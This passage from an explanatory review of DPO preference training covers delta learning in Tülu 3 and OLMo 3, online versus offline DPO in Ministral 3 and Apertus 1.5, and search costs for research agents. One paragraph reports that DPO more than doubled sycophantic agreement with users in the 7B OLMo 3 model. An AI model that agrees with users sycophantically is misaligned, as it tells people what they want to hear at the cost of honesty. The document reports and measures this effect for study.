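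The main experiment used the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B and the original Tülu 3 prompts. For each prompt, a small model wrote the chosen response and an even smaller one from the same family wrote the rejected response. The figures are averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
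| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own pairs | 63.0 |

Qwen 2.5 3B scores 57.5 on these benchmarks, about the same as the starting model, yet its responses helped as much as those of far larger models. Geng and colleagues assumed that the larger model's response in each pair was better, and GPT-4o agreed for 80.5% of the pairs. When they used GPT-4o's labels instead, the average was 62.9, so a strong judge brought no overall benefit.

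They then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Results improved as the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses grew, up to a gap of about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Improving the chosen responses helped until they were about as good as the starting model's, and made little difference after that. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of the chosen response matters most. Pan's poorer chosen responses may have been worse than the starting model's own, which would reconcile the two results. The studies also used different benchmarks.

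Two of the pairings made the model worse. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen response, and the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. DPO lowered the probability of both responses, and Geng and colleagues suspect that this discouraged good behaviour because both responses were much better than the starting model's own.

Why would a model learn anything from two worse ones? Geng and colleagues answer this for a simple classifier, where each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions. A model is more accurate the closer its direction is to the true one, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them. Let this cosine be $\alpha_0$ for the student, $\alpha_c$ for the better teacher and $\alpha_r$ for the worse one. Learning to prefer the better teacher's answers moves the student along the difference between the teachers, which can improve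 it if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, s$$

Here $s$ measures how much that difference reinforces the student's existing errors. If the teachers' cosines are 0.3 and 0.2 and the student's is 0.6, the student can improve as long as $s$ is below about 0.11. With the same teachers and a student that starts at 0.95, $s$ must be below about 0.01. With many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular, so $s$ is usually close to zero.

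Geng and colleagues' result is the strongest counterexample to the idea that DPO needs the policy's own responses. The starting model wrote none of the responses in their successful pairs, and nobody judged those responses individually. But the researchers compared their pairs with another stored dataset, so pairs of new responses from the model being trained might have done better than either.

### OLMo 3 and the habits of the chosen model

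The Allen Institute used delta learning for OLMo 3 Think, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Few open models provide this kind of reasoning, so the developers couldn't assemble a varied pool of responses as they had for Tülu 3. Instead, they used Qwen3 32B to write the chosen responses to 200,000 prompts and Qwen3 0.6B to write the rejected ones, then trained for one pass over the data. *Olmo 3* cites SmolLM3, a small model Hugging Face released in 2025, as one of the few earlier reasoning models trained with a preference stage and as a precedent for pairing responses from models of different reasoning ability.

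The developers tested whether the contrast between chosen and rejected responses was necessary. A 7-billion-parameter version averaged 70.3 before preference training. Further fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's responses lowered this to 64.5, while DPO with those responses as the chosen ones raised it to 72.9. Qwen3 32B scored 83.2, so its responses were not weak in Geng and colleagues' sense. The result confirms that a contrast can help where imitation hurts, but it provides little evidence about learning from models worse than the student.

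The developers did use a judge for OLMo 3 Instruct, which answers without long reasoning. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the model's preference data combined 125,000 delta pairs, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. The OLMo developers report that the first two kinds had complementary benefits.

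Always choosing the same model's response can also teach the policy that model's bad habits. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and remained high after reinforcement learning. Training on the judged pairs alone produced less sycophancy than training on the delta pairs alone.

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B underperformed when used with the prompts from OLMo 2 1B's preference data. The researchers also built pairs from a wider range of models, which makes it harder for the policy to rely only on superficial differences between two models.

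### Online DPO in Ministral 3 and Apertus 1.5

Mistral used online DPO for Ministral 3, a family of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each prompt, the current policy generates two responses, and a reward model estimates the probability that each is better. The policy trains on those probabilities as soft labels. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes nearly the same procedure.

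Mistral's developers say that online DPO improved alignment with human preferences significantly over both supervised fine-tuning and offline DPO. They found it particularly useful against endless repetition, and they automatically mark any response stuck in a loop as the loser. Other models' stored responses would rarely contain this policy's loops, so sampling new responses from the policy has a clear advantage here.

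The Swiss team behind *Apertus 1.5* published a more detailed comparison. They took about 246,000 prompts from OLMo 3 Instruct's preference data and discarded the original responses. For the offline pairs, 24 models answered every prompt, and the team paired the best response with the worst. For the online pairs, the 8-billion-parameter policy wrote 12 responses per prompt, and the judge scored them for helpfulness. These are the results from an intermediate version of the 8-billion-parameter model:

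| Training | Development benchmarks | Held-out benchmarks | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4 | 49.3 | 20.4 | 78.2 |
| Offline DPO | 54.0 | 50.8 | 49.9 | 80.8 |
| Online DPO | 54.6 | 52.0 | 38.6 | 83.9 |
| Offline, then online | 55.4 | 53.5 | 49.4 | 85.0 |
| Offline and online pairs together | 55.5 | 53.8 | 41.1 | 85.0 |

For Apertus, online DPO did slightly better than offline DPO on average, and combining them worked better than either alone. Offline DPO was 11 points ahead on AlpacaEval, although Lanchantin and colleagues had found a large online advantage on a version of that test. Their offline responses came from the starting model, whereas more than three quarters of Apertus's chosen responses came from models with at least 30 billion parameters. Apertus could therefore learn a style of answer that it would rarely have produced itself.

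When the team repeated the test on the final supervised checkpoints, online DPO matched the mixture. They used online DPO alone for the released 8-billion-parameter model because it was simpler.

The same recipe worked less well for the 70-billion-parameter model, which gave short answers after an earlier stage of reinforcement learning.

| Training of the 70B model | Average score | Chat score | Mean length in tokens | Degenerate outputs |
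|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 19.5 | 253 | 10.6% |
| Online DPO | 55.5 | 24.2 | 231 | 2.2% |
| Offline DPO | 56.1 | 39.5 | 501 | 10.6% |

Online DPO removed most of the degenerate outputs but left the answers short, probably because the judge had few long ones to choose from. Offline DPO using other models' responses doubled the answer length, but it didn't reduce the degenerate outputs, and the instruction-following score fell from 88.5 to 84.1. The team therefore ran offline DPO first and online DPO second, the same order that worked for Zephyr in Sun and colleagues' experiments. The released model produced degenerate outputs 3.3% of the time.

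For the larger model, the offline stage ran on 16 computing nodes and the online stage on 144, although the online run took less than 12 hours. It generated about 1.9 million responses in a single pass through the prompts.

### OffSeeker and the cost of interaction

A research agent has to search the web and read pages to produce each new response, while a chatbot can generate one without using outside services. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues found that 50 updates of GRPO cost about $350 in search fees for an 8-billion-parameter agent. Each update took 20 to 30 minutes, so all 50 took 17 to 25 hours. Bursts of searches also risked hitting the search providers' limits.

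One recipe for training Qwen3-8B uses preference data collected only once. The developers first fine-tuned the model on 33,000 records of successful research, then had it attempt each task several times and used a language model to score the attempts. They paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst and dropped ties, leaving about 21,000 pairs.

DPO raised the agent's scores on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. The claim in the paper's title, that online reinforcement learning "is not all you need", is reasonable if it means that an agent can improve without it. The evidence that offline training is just as good is weaker. WebExplorer-8B, an agent trained with reinforcement learning, scored higher on three of the benchmarks and lower on the other three. The two agents were also trained on different research records, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect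 of the final training method.

The same results suggest that online training sometimes adds much more for other agents. Reinforcement learning improved WebSailor-v2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, by 6.7 to 15.8 points over its supervised version on the four benchmarks where both versions have scores. For DeepDive-9B, the change ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 3.0.

Zhou and colleagues list their search cost as zero, but that covers only training. Collecting the research records also required searches. At their price of $1 per 1,000 searches and an average of 11.2 tool calls per task, 33,000 records would cost up to $370, and the attempts used for DPO would add to this. Other researchers can avoid these search costs by training on the published records.

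### Why recipes are weak evidence

The offline and online runs in the Apertus comparison differed in judge, learning rate and version of the DPO loss, as well as in the source of the responses. An earlier online test also had a bug that made the starting model write all the responses, so it was in effect offline DPO on the model's own responses. At the best learning rate, this test gained 4.4 points, compared with 3.7 for pairs from other models. At two other learning rates it gained only 3.3 and 3.2, so which source looked better depended on the learning rate.

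DPO on stored preference pairs can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to the pairs. Instella-MoE's developers reused OLMo 3 Think's pairs, and DPO made their model less accurate. The model divides its work among many small subnetworks, and in earlier training the developers had used extra rules to spread the load evenly. When they switched those rules off for DPO, the same pairs improved helpfulness and preserved the model's reasoning.

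Later reinforcement learning can hide the effect of the preference stage. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Think, DPO lowered the IFEval score from 77.9 to 75.9, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 82.3. DPO still seemed worthwhile overall, since the average score after reinforcement learning was 74.1 with DPO and 71.9 without it. But each figure comes from a single run, and the developers filtered the reinforcement-learning prompts separately for each starting model.

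Developers tend to publish the recipes that worked, so a failed attempt at online DPO may never appear in a report. A team that uses stored preference pairs may have found them better, or may have lacked the hardware for anything else. The companies with the most capable closed models disclose little about their preference data, so outsiders can't tell whether they still pay people to compare newly generated responses.
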